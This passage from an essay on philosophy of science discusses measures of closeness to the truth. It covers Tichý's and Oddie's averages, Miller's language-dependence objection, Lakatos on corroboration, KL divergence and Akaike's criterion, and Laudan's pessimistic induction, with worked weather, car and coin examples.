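In the weather example, the natural measure of distance between two days is the number of features on which they differ. If today is hot, rainy and windy, a hot, rainy, still day is at a distance of 1 and a cold, dry, still day is at a distance of 3. A forecast that leaves something open allows several days, and Tichý proposes averaging their distances from today.

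| Forecast | True or false | Distances of the days it allows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | False | 1 | 1.0 |
| Hot or dry | True | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 3 | 3.0 |

Here the false forecast "hot, rainy and still" is closer to the truth than the true forecast "hot or dry". This seems right, because someone who believed "hot, rainy and still" would be wrong only about the wind, while someone who believed only "hot or dry" would hardly know what to expect. One false forecast can also be closer to the truth than another, which is impossible on Popper's definition.

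Hilpinen's version compares only the nearest and the farthest state that each theory allows. The nearest state that a true theory allows is always the actual one, so no false theory can be closer to the truth than a true one. Newton's theory then does no better than an empty truth, as on Popper's definition. Averaging avoids this, but oddly it gives "hot or dry" an average distance of 1.5, the same as saying nothing. This is because the two days that "hot or dry" rules out (cold, rainy and windy, and cold, rainy and still) have distances of 1 and 2, which also average 1.5.

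### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Miller's main objection to the likeness approach is that the number of mistakes depends on the language in which we count them. He imagined people who describe the weather with two unfamiliar words:

- A day is Minnesotan if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry.
- A day is Arizonan if it is hot and windy or cold and still.

These people say whether a day is hot or cold, Minnesotan or not, and Arizonan or not. They can describe every day that we can. Today, which is hot, rainy and windy, is for them hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Here is how three false forecasts do in the two languages:

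| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new language | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The order is now reversed, and the forecast that seemed wrong about everything is the best, although neither the weather nor the forecasts have changed.

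Logic alone does not show which words are basic. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial to us because we have to define it using "hot" and "rainy", but our word "rainy" could seem just as artificial to someone who grew up with the new language. They would define a rainy day as one that is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan.

Miller points out in a comment on Critical Rationalism's post that Popper's definition does not have this problem, because translating two theories does not change what follows from them. But that definition never ranks one false theory as closer to the truth than another. The likeness approach does, though only by using more than logic.

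Some philosophers answer that certain words match real divisions in nature and others do not. "Rainy" does, because rain wets the ground on both hot and cold days. "Minnesotan" covers hot rainy days and cold dry days, which have nothing in common that would explain why they should share a name, and the word will not appear in any useful law about the weather. The philosopher David Armstrong thought science's job was to find out which properties are real. Barnes, in *Truthlikeness, Translation, and Approximate Causal Explanation*, accepts that Miller raised a profound problem for objective progress, and also looks for the solution in what causes what.

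The difficulty with this answer is that we may be wrong about the divisions. A chemist in 1770 would have counted "contains phlogiston" among the real properties of a metal and ranked theories accordingly. Someone who learns only that it is raining cannot tell whether "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy" until they know which language to count in. But fallibilists already accept that they may be wrong about such things. We can have evidence that rain is a real kind of weather and that Minnesotan weather is not, and change our minds if the evidence changes.

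In 1978, Tichý instead denied that the two languages say the same thing. In our language, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in one respect, but their supposed translations differ in three. If a possible state of the world is partly defined by which states are next to it, at least one of the translations must be wrong. Kit Fine has recently endorsed this kind of answer. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, also argues against Miller's demand that a ranking stay the same when we translate the theories.

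This removes the contradiction but creates a serious problem. Two weather forecasters using different languages could make what looks like the same forecast about the same weather, yet one would be close to the truth and the other far from it. They would have no common standard for judging which language was better, which is much like the incommensurability that Kuhn described. Anyone who wants to say that science as a whole gets less wrong has to hold that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others. That view suits Deutsch, who already believes that explanations describe what is really there.

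### Reversals in numbers

Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, extended his argument from words to numbers, which may seem safer because 9 is clearly closer to 8 than 9 billion is. Fitelson, in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, restates it with two quantities, such as the velocities of two objects.

Suppose one car is parked, another is moving at 40 kilometers per hour, and Anna and Ben each estimate both speeds. We can also describe the cars with two other quantities, P and Q. P is the moving car's speed minus twice the parked car's speed. Q is twice the moving car's speed minus three times the parked car's.

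| Quantity | True value | Anna's value | Ben's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the parked car | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed of the moving car | 40 | 49 | 40 |
| P | 40 | 37 | 32 |
| Q | 80 | 80 | 68 |

Ben is closer on both speeds, and Anna is closer on both P and Q. The two pairs contain the same information, because we can also work out the speeds from P and Q. The parked car's speed is Q minus twice P, and the moving car's speed is twice Q minus three times P. These formulas are no more complicated than the ones that defined P and Q.

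Some reversals involve quantities that people use, so they are harder to dismiss than those involving "Minnesotan" or P and Q, which nobody measures. Suppose a runner's speed is 10 kilometers per hour, and one person guesses 6 and another guesses 15. The guess of 6 is closer, with an error of 4 instead of 5. But many runners prefer to use pace, in minutes per kilometer. The true pace is 6 minutes per kilometer, and the guesses of 6 and 15 kilometers per hour become paces of 10 and 4. The guess of 15 kilometers per hour is then closer, with an error of 2 instead of 4.

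Which of two false theories is closer to the truth sometimes depends on what we use them for. Suppose one person overestimates the speeds of two cars in the same lane by 5 kilometers per hour each, while another overestimates one car's speed by 3 and underestimates the other's by 3. The first person is exactly right about how fast one car is catching up with the other, and the second is wrong by 6. The first person's estimates are therefore more useful to a driver who wants to avoid a crash, even though each one is less accurate.

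Another way to avoid reversals is to weigh errors against the uncertainty of the measurements. If a radar gun measures each car's speed independently to within 1 kilometer per hour, Ben's estimates fit the measurements much better than Anna's. They still do if we convert everything into P and Q, provided we also convert the uncertainties, which become larger and are no longer independent. But if an instrument measured P and Q directly, with equal and independent errors, Anna's estimates would fit better. We can therefore use this method to find which theory better fits a given set of measurements, but not which is closer to the truth regardless of how anyone measures.

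Reversals are most likely when two theories are about equally wrong. A reversal is fairly unlikely in Asimov's example of the shape of the Earth, because the flat-Earth theory gets the curvature wrong by about 300 times as much as the perfect-sphere theory does. Someone could invent a quantity that reverses this order, but would have trouble finding one that is useful in surveying.

### What philosophers propose now

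Several accounts of closeness to the truth have replaced Popper's. They mostly agree that, among forecasts that cover every kind of weather, those with fewer mistakes are closer to the truth. They disagree about forecasts that leave something open. The hardest case is a pair of true statements, one more informative than the other.

| Account | How it measures closeness | Which is closer if today is hot, rainy and windy? |
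|---|---|---|
| Oddie | Average distance of all the states a theory allows | "Hot or dry or windy" |
| Niiniluoto | Distance of the nearest state, combined with the sum of all the distances | "Hot or dry" |
| Schurz and Weingartner | True and false consequences, leaving out irrelevant ones | "Hot or dry" |
| Cevolani and Festa | How much a theory favors the true basic statements over the false ones | "Hot or dry or windy" |

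Popper would have said that "hot or dry" is closer to the truth, because both statements are true and it says more. Niiniluoto and the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner keep the principle that the more informative of two true statements is closer to the truth. Oddie rejects it, and an example like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia gives him some support. "There are 8 planets, or between 10 and 20" is true, and so is "there are 8 planets, or between 18 and 20". The second statement says more, but only because it rules out 10 to 17, which are the first statement's wrong answers nearest to 8. On Oddie's measure, the second statement's average distance from the truth is about 8.3, compared with 6.4 for the first.

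Niiniluoto's measure has an awkward result too. In its simplest form, which weights the nearest state and the sum equally, "cold, dry and still" comes out closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although the only difference is an extra mistake. This happens because the forecast with three mistakes allows only one state, which keeps its sum low. Giving the nearest state more than twice the weight of the sum fixes this case, but then someone has to choose the weights.

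Cevolani and Festa start from Popper's idea that truthlikeness combines truth with information, and they allow a theory to give partial information. "Hot or rainy" does not imply that it is hot, but it is hot on four of the six possible days that fit the statement, compared with four of all eight. So the statement gives a little information in favor of "hot", and the same amount in favor of "rainy". On a scale from −1 to 1, "hot or rainy" scores about 0.22, "cold or dry or still" scores about −0.14, and a truth that rules nothing out scores 0. This solves the problem that either-or statements would pose for Deutsch if he counted only basic assertions.

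*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* also proves the surprising result that this measure always gives the same ranking as Oddie's average. The measure starts from a theory's consequences and Oddie's from the likeness between possible states, so their agreement suggests that the ranking is more than an artifact of one method. But both take the basic statements for granted, so Miller's objection applies to them. It also applies to Schurz and Weingartner's account, because which consequences are relevant depends on the language.

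The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers compares theories by what they permit and forbid. A law can be wrong because it allows something that nature rules out, or because it rules out something that nature allows. In the basic version of his account, one law is closer to the truth than another if the other makes all the same mistakes and at least one more. The ranking doesn't depend on counting features, so translation doesn't affect it. But, as with Deutsch's definition, if one law avoids some of another's mistakes and makes a single new one, the two can't be ranked. In later work, Kuipers (2016) distinguishes what a theory accepts from what it rejects, an idea he credits largely to Cevolani, Crupi and Festa (2011). Fine bases his account on the particular facts that would make a statement true, and uses them to explain how possibilities are related.

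Work published in 2026 has moved away from the search for one measure. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, scores selected claims from 0 to 1 by how far they are from the measured values, then averages the scores, giving more weight to more relevant claims. He distinguishes this from truthlikeness because he does not compare a theory with the complete truth. An earlier rule averaged claims two at a time, so the result depended on the order. If "hot" scores 1 and "dry" and "still" score 0, averaging "hot" with "dry" first gives a final score of 0.25, while averaging "dry" with "still" first gives 0.5. Romero averages all three at once, which gives a third in any order.

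He accepts that there is no unique choice of scales and weights. The choice can greatly affect a theory's score. Suppose a claim scores 1 minus the ratio of its error to some standard amount. Newton's theory gives half the correct deflection of starlight, so it scores 0.5 if the standard is the correct deflection. If the standard is one degree, it scores more than 0.999. High scores on many minor claims can also make up for a serious error on an important one.

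*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) similarly argues that one model scientists know to be simplified, such as one that ignores friction, can be closer than another to something we take to be more realistic, even if nobody has a complete description of the world. What counts as "close" depends on the context. In *Verisimilitude*, Northcott (2013) goes further and compares only models of particular situations, according to how accurately they capture the strengths of the causes at work. He concludes that progress means mastering particular problems, and gives up the idea of a global advance.

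If Northcott is right, the less-wrong thesis holds for Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight, but not for physics as a whole. This may be too cautious, because some theories share most of their parts, so we can compare the parts that differ. Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) treats special relativity as Newton's laws with a different rule for converting measurements between moving observers, and holds that special relativity is closer to the truth than Newton's mechanics.

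Deutsch could also define "truer" better by comparing theories' answers to a list of questions. One theory is truer than another if its answer to every question is at least as close to the truth, and its answer to at least one is closer. If the questions are how fast Mercury's perihelion shifts, how much starlight bends and how fast changes in gravity travel, general relativity is truer than Newton's theory however we weigh them, because its answers to all three are closer to the truth. New mistakes also matter less than under Deutsch's own definition, because a mistake can upset the ranking only if it makes the answer to one of the questions worse.

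But the ranking covers only the questions on the list, and some questions have no obvious scale. We can say how far Newton's figure for the deflection of starlight is from the correct one, but if physicists eventually replace curved spacetime with something nobody has yet imagined, they won't be able to use the weather example to decide whether "curved spacetime" was closer to it than "a force".

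## Can we tell which theory is closer to the truth?

Anyone who knows that today is hot, rainy and windy can count the mistakes in a forecast. Physicists can't count the mistakes in a theory of gravity this way, because they don't know the final truth about gravity. If they did, they would adopt it, and only historians would care whether Newton or Einstein had come closer.

Laudan and other critics turned this into an objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts as a dilemma. The objection is that the idea of closeness to the truth is useless, because if we can find out the truth, we do not need to know how close a theory comes to it, and if we cannot, we have no way to measure the distance.

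This argument overlooks some cases. People who know the right answer may still want to judge how close earlier attempts came, as Asimov did with the shape of the Earth. We can also sometimes tell which of two guesses is closer without knowing the answer. A surveyor who has established only that a mountain is more than 3,000 meters high can be sure that 2,000 is a better guess than 1,000, though she cannot say how wrong either is. And people often estimate quantities they cannot observe. If a coin lands heads in about 60% of a few hundred tosses, we can say with some confidence that its chance of landing heads is near 0.6.

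Learning something true can take us further from the truth. Suppose someone believes that the solar system has either 7 or 100 planets, then learns, correctly, that it has more than 7. She will conclude that it has 100. The actual number is 8, so her old belief was off by 46.5 planets on average, and her new one is off by 92. On some measures, learning a truth guarantees progress if everything else a person believes about the subject is already true, but people rarely know that it is.

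### From past tests to closeness

Corroboration, Popper's term for a theory's record in past tests, does not by itself show that the theory is close to the truth. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, argued in *Popper on Demarcation and Induction* (1974) that something has to connect the two.

Lakatos compared the method of Popper's 1934 book to a game. The rules tell scientists to propose bold theories, test them severely and reject those that fail. Nothing in these rules implies that people who play well will learn anything about the world, so even the most radical skeptic could accept the whole book. The idea of closeness to the truth later gave the game a goal, but scientists still needed a way to tell whether they were getting closer. Lakatos therefore asked Popper to accept a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle that when corroboration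 increases, this is a sign that science is getting closer to the truth. He compared increasing corroboration to the birds above Columbus's ship, which were a sign that land might be near.

Popper argued that any principle of induction either needs a further principle to justify it, and so on forever, or must be known without experience. Lakatos replied that this objection applies only to a principle that someone claims to have proved, and that his own was a conjecture.

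Lakatos admitted that the principle achieved little. Columbus would have found out if the birds had misled him, but only God could see whether our best theories are as close to the truth as scientists think. Lakatos also expected Popper to call the principle arbitrary, and he quoted Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. His defense was that Popper already let scientists accept reports of observations by a decision, so they could accept in the same way that physics is closer to the truth than astrology.

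Popper's answers varied. He called himself an optimist because our theories can get closer to the truth, but Lakatos pointed out that this could happen without our ever knowing. In *Objective Knowledge* Popper went further and wrote that corroboration indicates how close to the truth a theory appears to be at the time, though it doesn't measure how close the theory is. In 1974 he admitted a whiff of inductivism in his argument that a well-tested theory's success would be an accident if the theory were far from the truth.

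Garcia-Duque (2002), in *Four Central Issues in Popper's Theory of Science*, defends Popper against Lakatos. He says that the judgment that one theory is closer to the truth than another is only a guess, and covers only the few theories people have proposed. It is not a prediction of how they will do in later tests. But this does not explain why we should guess that the best-tested theory is closest to the truth, rather than the worst-tested one. If Popper has a reason, it is the kind of link between test results and truth that Lakatos wanted. Without one, the opposite guess is just as good.

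Corroboration also can't rank refuted theories, which is where the less-wrong view needs it most. Miller (2014) points out in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* that every refuted theory has a corroboration of −1, the lowest possible value on Popper's scale. Kepler's theory and Newton's therefore get the same score. Miller thinks that tests should be able to count against the assumption that two false theories are equally close to the truth. He sketches a replacement measure, which is 1 minus the probability, before any tests, that either the theory or the report of the evidence is true. This can be positive even for a refuted theory.

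This measure does not distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. If the evidence contradicts the theory, they cannot both be true, so the score is 1 minus the probability of the theory minus the probability of the evidence. Suppose all eight kinds of day were equally probable beforehand, and today turns out hot, rainy and windy. The forecasts "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" both score 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, although the first is wrong only about the temperature and the second is wrong about everything.

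Popper required good theories to pass some of their tests. Joseph Agassi objected to this requirement, and thought that science can grow without corroboration. In *Falsificationism versus Corroborationism*, Tachibana agrees with Agassi and retells his thought experiment about a universe in which every test refutes the theory it tests. Agassi thought that the people there would still have science. Tachibana adds that they would be making progress, because each new theory explains both what its predecessor explained and the facts that refuted that predecessor, and so has more true consequences.

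Those scientists would learn some facts, since every refutation brings an accepted report of what happened. But having more true consequences does not make a false theory closer to the truth, as the example of planets made of green cheese showed. Nobody there could use the latest theory to do something new either, because it would fail the first time they tried. Agassi (1981) himself remarked that Popper developed the idea of closeness to the truth because of a deficiency in his theory of corroboration.

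Deutsch offers only the hope that correcting apparent flaws will remove real ones. He adds that most conjectures are errors and that there may be no right error to make next. His position is consistent, but Lakatos would have said that a skeptic can have the same hope.

Deutsch also writes that we "rightly expect" the predictions of quantum theory and general relativity to come true in any experiment now proposed, although he thinks both theories are presumably false. By his own definition, to expect a result is only to think that a different one would create a problem for the theory. People usually mean more than that. Someone about to drive across a bridge wants to know whether it will hold, and she can't learn this from the fact that its collapse would create a problem for physics.

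### Why rely on a well-tested theory?

In *Rational Prediction* (1981), Salmon argued that a philosophy of science without induction has to account for practical predictions. He begins with a physicist on an airplane who bet that a child's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. The physicist won a drink, and would have lost very little if he had been wrong. But the physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a Chicago stadium, had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction, and a mistake could have destroyed the city.

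Many incompatible laws fit everything people have observed so far, so an engineer who wants a prediction has to choose one. Popper told her to choose the best corroborated law. But he also insisted that corroboration describes a law's past performance and can't be used to predict its future performance. He therefore has difficulty explaining why she should pay attention to it.

Popper's ally John Watkins argued that someone choosing between two theories should choose the better corroborated one because she has nothing else to go on. Salmon replied that she could also toss a coin, or count the letters in each theory and choose the shorter one. If Watkins meant that she has no other rational basis for choosing, he had assumed what he needed to show. Popper himself answered that we should not rely on any theory, but should prefer the best-tested one as a basis for action, because nothing is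 more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon noted that if a skeptic is right that no method of prediction is more rational than another, people who believe fortune cookies can also say that nothing is more rational than their method.

Miller thinks Salmon's question rests on a mistake, because people do not act on the basis of theories. They think of things to do, then use science to find out what is wrong with those ideas. For example, an engineer designs a bridge, works out from the laws of mechanics that a beam would break, and rejects the design. The more laws she knows, the more designs she can rule out. Engineers find the rules of thumb behind working designs through long trial and error, not by deducing them from theories.

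This is a fair description of engineering, but the same question comes up again when the engineer criticizes the design. Maxwell's example of a law of gravity that changes after 2050 can be adapted to steel. Under a law by which steel loses its strength after 2050, any steel bridge that has to last longer is a bad design, and the tests so far give her no reason to use the ordinary law instead. In 1974 Popper had already given much the same answer as Miller. He said critics should use the best-tested theories because we should adopt critical methods that have withstood severe criticism. Salmon objected that he was still criticizing those methods himself.

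Miller admits that his account is incomplete. If one kind of bridge has failed less often than another, it is common sense to build the first kind, but Miller says that whether his philosophy can endorse this advice is part of perhaps the hardest question it faces. *David Miller and Rationality without "Good Reasons"?* argues that Miller is too radical, even by Popper's standards, in holding that rational action needs no good reasons.

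Engineers also rely on Newton's mechanics, even though it has failed some tests, because it is very nearly correct at the low speeds that matter for structures such as bridges. So they need a reason to think a theory's predictions will be close enough, rather than a list of theories that have survived testing.

### Expected closeness

Niiniluoto's answer, which he first worked out in 1977, is to estimate a theory's closeness to the truth in the way we estimate a coin's chance of landing heads. List the possible truths, and work out how close the theory would be to each. Then average these values, giving each possible truth a weight equal to its probability on the evidence:

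expected closeness of A = sum over all possible truths of (closeness of A if that is the truth) × (probability of that truth on the evidence)

Suppose a woman in a windowless room has learned from a reliable colleague that exactly one of the words "hot", "rainy" and "windy" is wrong about today, and she thinks the three cases are equally probable. The table gives the number of mistakes each forecast makes in each case. A forecast with a lower average number of mistakes has a higher expected closeness to the truth.

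| Forecast | If it is cold, rainy and windy | If it is hot, dry and windy | If it is hot, rainy and still | Probability that the forecast is true | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Cold, dry and still | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

She is certain that "hot, rainy and windy" is false, but it has the best expected score of any forecast that covers all three features. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" may be entirely true, but it has a lower expected score. People want to make this kind of judgment about Newton's theory, which they are sure is false but think is close to the truth.

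Expected closeness answers the second half of the dilemma, since she can calculate it without knowing what the weather is. It also provides the link between evidence and closeness that Lakatos asked for. But it needs probabilities for the possible truths, which Popper refused to assign to theories, so it relies on the inductive assumption he wanted to avoid. Like any Bayesian calculation, it covers only the possibilities she has thought of. She also has to decide beforehand which features count as mistakes, and Miller's reversals of the weather forecasts showed that this is a real choice.

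### Ranking wrong models of a coin

Statisticians can rank false models without any list of possible truths. Suppose that a bent coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. One model gives the chance as 0.5 and another as 0.9, so both are wrong. The usual measure of how wrong they are, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, compares the probabilities that the model gives to heads and tails with the true ones, using natural logarithms:

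- Model 0.5: 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 0.020
- Model 0.9: 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 0.311

The numbers show how fast evidence builds up against each model when it is compared with the true chance. The odds against model 0.5 typically double about every 34 tosses, while those against model 0.9 double about every two.

These calculations use the true chance, which nobody knows. But each distance is the difference between two averages, one for the truth and one for the model:

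| Chance of heads | Average logarithm of the probability given to each result | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the truth) | −0.673 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | −0.984 | 0.311 |

If we subtract one model's distance from the other's, the truth's own average of −0.673 cancels out. The gap of 0.291 per toss is the difference between −0.693 and −0.984, and anyone can estimate it from the tosses alone. Each head favors model 0.9 by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.588, and each tail favors model 0.5 by ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.609. If 57 of 100 tosses are heads, the estimated gap is 0.43 × 1.609 − 0.57 × 0.588, or about 0.36 in favor of model 0.5. If 63 are heads, it is about 0.23. The tosses would put the models in the wrong order only if at least 74 were heads, which happens with this coin in fewer than one in a hundred sets of 100 tosses.

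In the early 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike extended this idea to models with adjustable numbers. Such a model looks closer to the truth than it is, because statisticians judge it by the same data they used to choose its numbers. Akaike showed that this raises the model's sum of logarithms by about 1 for each adjustable number, if there is plenty of data and the model is not too wrong. His criterion therefore subtracts 1 from the sum for each adjustable number.

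For example, suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, and compare the fair-coin model with one that leaves the chance open. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the open model fits best with a chance of 0.6 and has a total of −67.3, while the fair-coin model has −69.3. Taking off 1 lowers the open model's total to −68.3, which is still higher. After 55 heads, the open model fits best with 0.55, and its total falls from −68.8 to −69.8 after taking off 1, so the fair-coin model scores higher. This is a mistake, because 0.55 is closer to the true chance than 0.5 is. With thousands of tosses, such a mistake becomes very unlikely.

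So people can learn from evidence which of two wrong models is closer to the truth, without knowing the truth or giving either model a probability. The same measure distinguishes Kepler's theory from Newton's, though both have a corroboration of −1. If errors of measurement follow a bell curve, the distance from the truth grows with the square of a theory's error. For the shift of Mercury's perihelion, Kepler's theory is off by 575 arcseconds per century and Newton's by 43, so Kepler's is about 180 times as far from the truth. Renaming the results does not change the distance, since a rainy day has the same probability whatever people call it. But a theory has to allow for some error. A forecast that gives zero probability to the weather that occurs is infinitely far from the truth, and the measure can't distinguish it from other such forecasts.

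The ranking also covers only the conditions that people have sampled. Suppose one person explains the 0.6 by saying the coin is bent, and another by saying there is a magnet under the table. Both give the right probabilities, so both are at distance zero, although they disagree about the cause. On a different table with no magnet, the magnet theory would predict 0.5, but no number of tosses on the first table can show whether that is right. In the same way, the measure can't distinguish Newton's theory with a force from the later version with curved spacetime, because their predictions are identical. It therefore doesn't provide the ranking of explanations that Deutsch wants.

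Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, two American statisticians, use refutation to find out where a model fails, since they already know that it is false. They fit the model to real data, use it to simulate new data and look for differences between the two. Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 times in a row and then tails 40 times. A model with a constant 0.6 chance of heads matches the total number of heads, but its simulated tosses hardly ever include a run of even 20 heads. This suggests that something changed partway through, and that a better model should let the chance vary.

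Gelman and Shalizi use Bayesian models, but they see this as closer to Popper's method than to the textbook picture of Bayesians raising and lowering the probabilities of models. It also makes a refutation more useful by showing which part of the model to repair. The repaired model may not be closer to the truth, but statisticians can test whether it is by comparing the two models on new tosses.

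### Methods that must reach the truth

Whether following the rules of science must lead to the truth is partly a mathematical question. Formal learning theory studies how someone should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*. Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly are among the philosophers who developed it. Its ideal suits a fallibilist because, as Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* explains, ideal inquiry settles on the truth as evidence accumulates, though it may never produce certainty.

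Counting moons is a simple example of theories becoming less wrong. Galileo saw four moons of Jupiter in 1610, and Edward Barnard found a fifth in 1892. Suppose that astronomers always hold that Jupiter has exactly as many moons as they have seen. Each discovery refutes their theory, and the next theory is closer to the truth by one moon. If the number of moons is finite, and astronomers eventually see them all and make no mistaken sightings, they will reach the right number and keep it. They will never know that they have reached it, because there might always be another moon to find.

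Discarding refuted theories does not guarantee that their replacements are closer to the truth. An astronomer who believed that Jupiter had exactly four moons could respond to the discovery of a fifth by deciding that it had exactly a thousand. She would have replaced a refuted theory with an unrefuted one. But if Jupiter has 200 moons, her new theory is further from the truth than her old one, and no sighting will ever refute it.

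The successful rule works because astronomers always choose the most falsifiable theory that still fits the sightings. Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, call one theory simpler than another if it is more falsifiable and the two are incompatible. Any set of sightings that refutes "exactly five moons" also refutes "exactly four", so "exactly four" is the simpler theory. They judge a method by how directly it reaches the truth, and count reversals and cycles of opinion against it. An astronomer who guesses five moons after seeing four may go back to four when no fifth appears for a century, then return to five when one does. Someone who waits for the fifth moon changes her mind only once. This is a reason to prefer more falsifiable theories whether or not they are more probable.

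All such guarantees depend on what one assumes to be possible. Suppose someone predicts each toss of a coin from the tosses before it. If any sequence of heads and tails is possible, no rule can guarantee that her mistakes will ever stop, because for every rule there is a sequence that contradicts each of its predictions. If she can assume that the coin will land heads only a finite number of times, she can predict tails every time and will eventually stop making mistakes. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) determines exactly which sets of possibilities allow a method to succeed in this sense. It notes that the guarantee holds only if the truth belongs to the set, and that choosing the set is a separate commitment. It does not show that a successful method will prefer simple theories or change its predictions as seldom as possible.

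Deutsch, who expects even our best fundamental theories to be false, may doubt that the truth is among the possibilities physicists can now list. Even if we were guaranteed to reach the truth eventually, we usually couldn't infer from that whether today's theory is closer to it than yesterday's. The count of moons is an exception, because each refutation shows that there are more moons than astronomers thought. The discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit didn't show physicists in which direction their theory was wrong.

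## Does the history of science show an approach to the truth?

Nobody can measure how far today's theory of gravity is from the truth, but people can look for progress across a long series of theories. They might find it in three respects. Later theories may predict more accurately, the equations of earlier theories may survive in later ones as good approximations, and scientists' accounts of what exists may come closer to what does exist. A science can improve in one of these respects without improving in the others.

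Hardly anyone disputes that predictions have improved. Ptolemy placed the planets to within a few degrees, while Newton's theory is off by 43 arcseconds per century for Mercury's perihelion, and general relativity accounts for this discrepancy. Kuhn, Laudan and van Fraassen all accept progress of this kind. Popper and Deutsch think that theories describe the world, so they also need those descriptions to have become more accurate, and the historical record is much less clear on that.

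### Successful theories about things that do not exist

In 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote that scientists eventually admit that their celebrated discoveries were ridiculous mistakes. He concluded that later generations would see some of the science of his day the way his own generation saw medieval philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* treats such remarks as an early version of the pessimistic induction, the argument that because most successful past theories turned out to be false, present ones probably are too.

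Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, supplied the best-known evidence for it. He listed twelve theories that he thought were successful in their day, although the things they were about do not exist. They include:

- The caloric theory, on which heat is a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Scientists used it to explain how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions.
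- The phlogiston theory of burning and of metals.
- The theory of the optical ether, a medium that fills all space and carries waves of light. Physicists used it to explain reflection, refraction and polarization, and it led to the prediction of Fresnel's bright spot.

Laudan argues that a theory cannot be close to the truth if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were no genes, for example, no theory of genes could be nearly true. The ether theories were very successful even though there is no ether, so he concludes that success is no sign of closeness to the truth. He adds that for every successful theory about real things, one could find "half a dozen" successful theories about things that do not exist. He introduces this ratio with "I daresay" and gives no count. Some of his examples are also weak. The theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, for instance,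 never predicted anything as surprising as the bright spot.

His premise about central terms is also too strict, because a theory can be wrong about whether its main object exists and still be right about much else. Ether theorists were wrong about what carries light but right that light spreads as a wave, and the bright spot depends only on that.

The less-wrong view can accept the conclusion of the pessimistic induction. Popper's method does not entail that all theories are false, but the failure of earlier theories would support this claim. The philosopher William Newton-Smith argued in 1981 that we have good inductive grounds for expecting any theory to prove false within, say, 200 years, but that theories might still be getting nearer to the truth. Popper and Deutsch cannot use his argument, because they reject induction.

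Laudan's examples count more against the idea that accounts of what exists steadily improve. *How the growth of science ends theory change* (Fahrbach 2009) summarizes a favorite case, theories of light. Newton and others thought that light consists of particles. Later physicists replaced the particles with waves in the ether, then gave up the ether and kept the waves. Einstein brought particles back, and quantum mechanics introduced waves of probability. Each change let physicists predict more, but the successive accounts of what light is do not obviously get closer to the truth.

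### Popper's list

In his 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper listed about twenty cases in which a refutation led to something new. He did so partly to answer critics who said that refutations play little part in the history of science. The list starts in ancient Greece with Leucippus, who took the existence of motion to refute Parmenides's doctrine that nothing moves, and proposed that atoms move in empty space. It also includes Kepler's rejection of circular orbits and J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron, which refuted the idea that atoms are indivisible.

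Laudan lists the phlogiston theory as a successful theory about a substance that does not exist, while Popper lists Lavoisier's refutation of it as the beginning of modern chemistry. Both are right, since the theory's fall shows that success did not guarantee truth and that chemists learned something by giving it up.

Popper's list is good evidence that refutations can lead to better theories, but it cannot show how often they do, because he picked cases in which they did. It includes Thomas Young's experiments, which were evidence against particles of light, and Philipp Lenard's, which led Einstein to reintroduce them. Physicists learned from both refutations, but the second moved them back toward their earlier view that light consists of particles.

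### Theories that nobody had thought of

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a different induction from history. He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it was the best they could think of, when a quite different theory that nobody had yet conceived would have fitted their evidence as well. He concluded that this is probably still happening.

One of Kyle Stanford's examples is Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, so that the parent's body produces the features of the child's. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because they develop from the same inherited material.

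If he is right, Niiniluoto's averages over possible truths are often unreliable, because the real successor is missing from the list.

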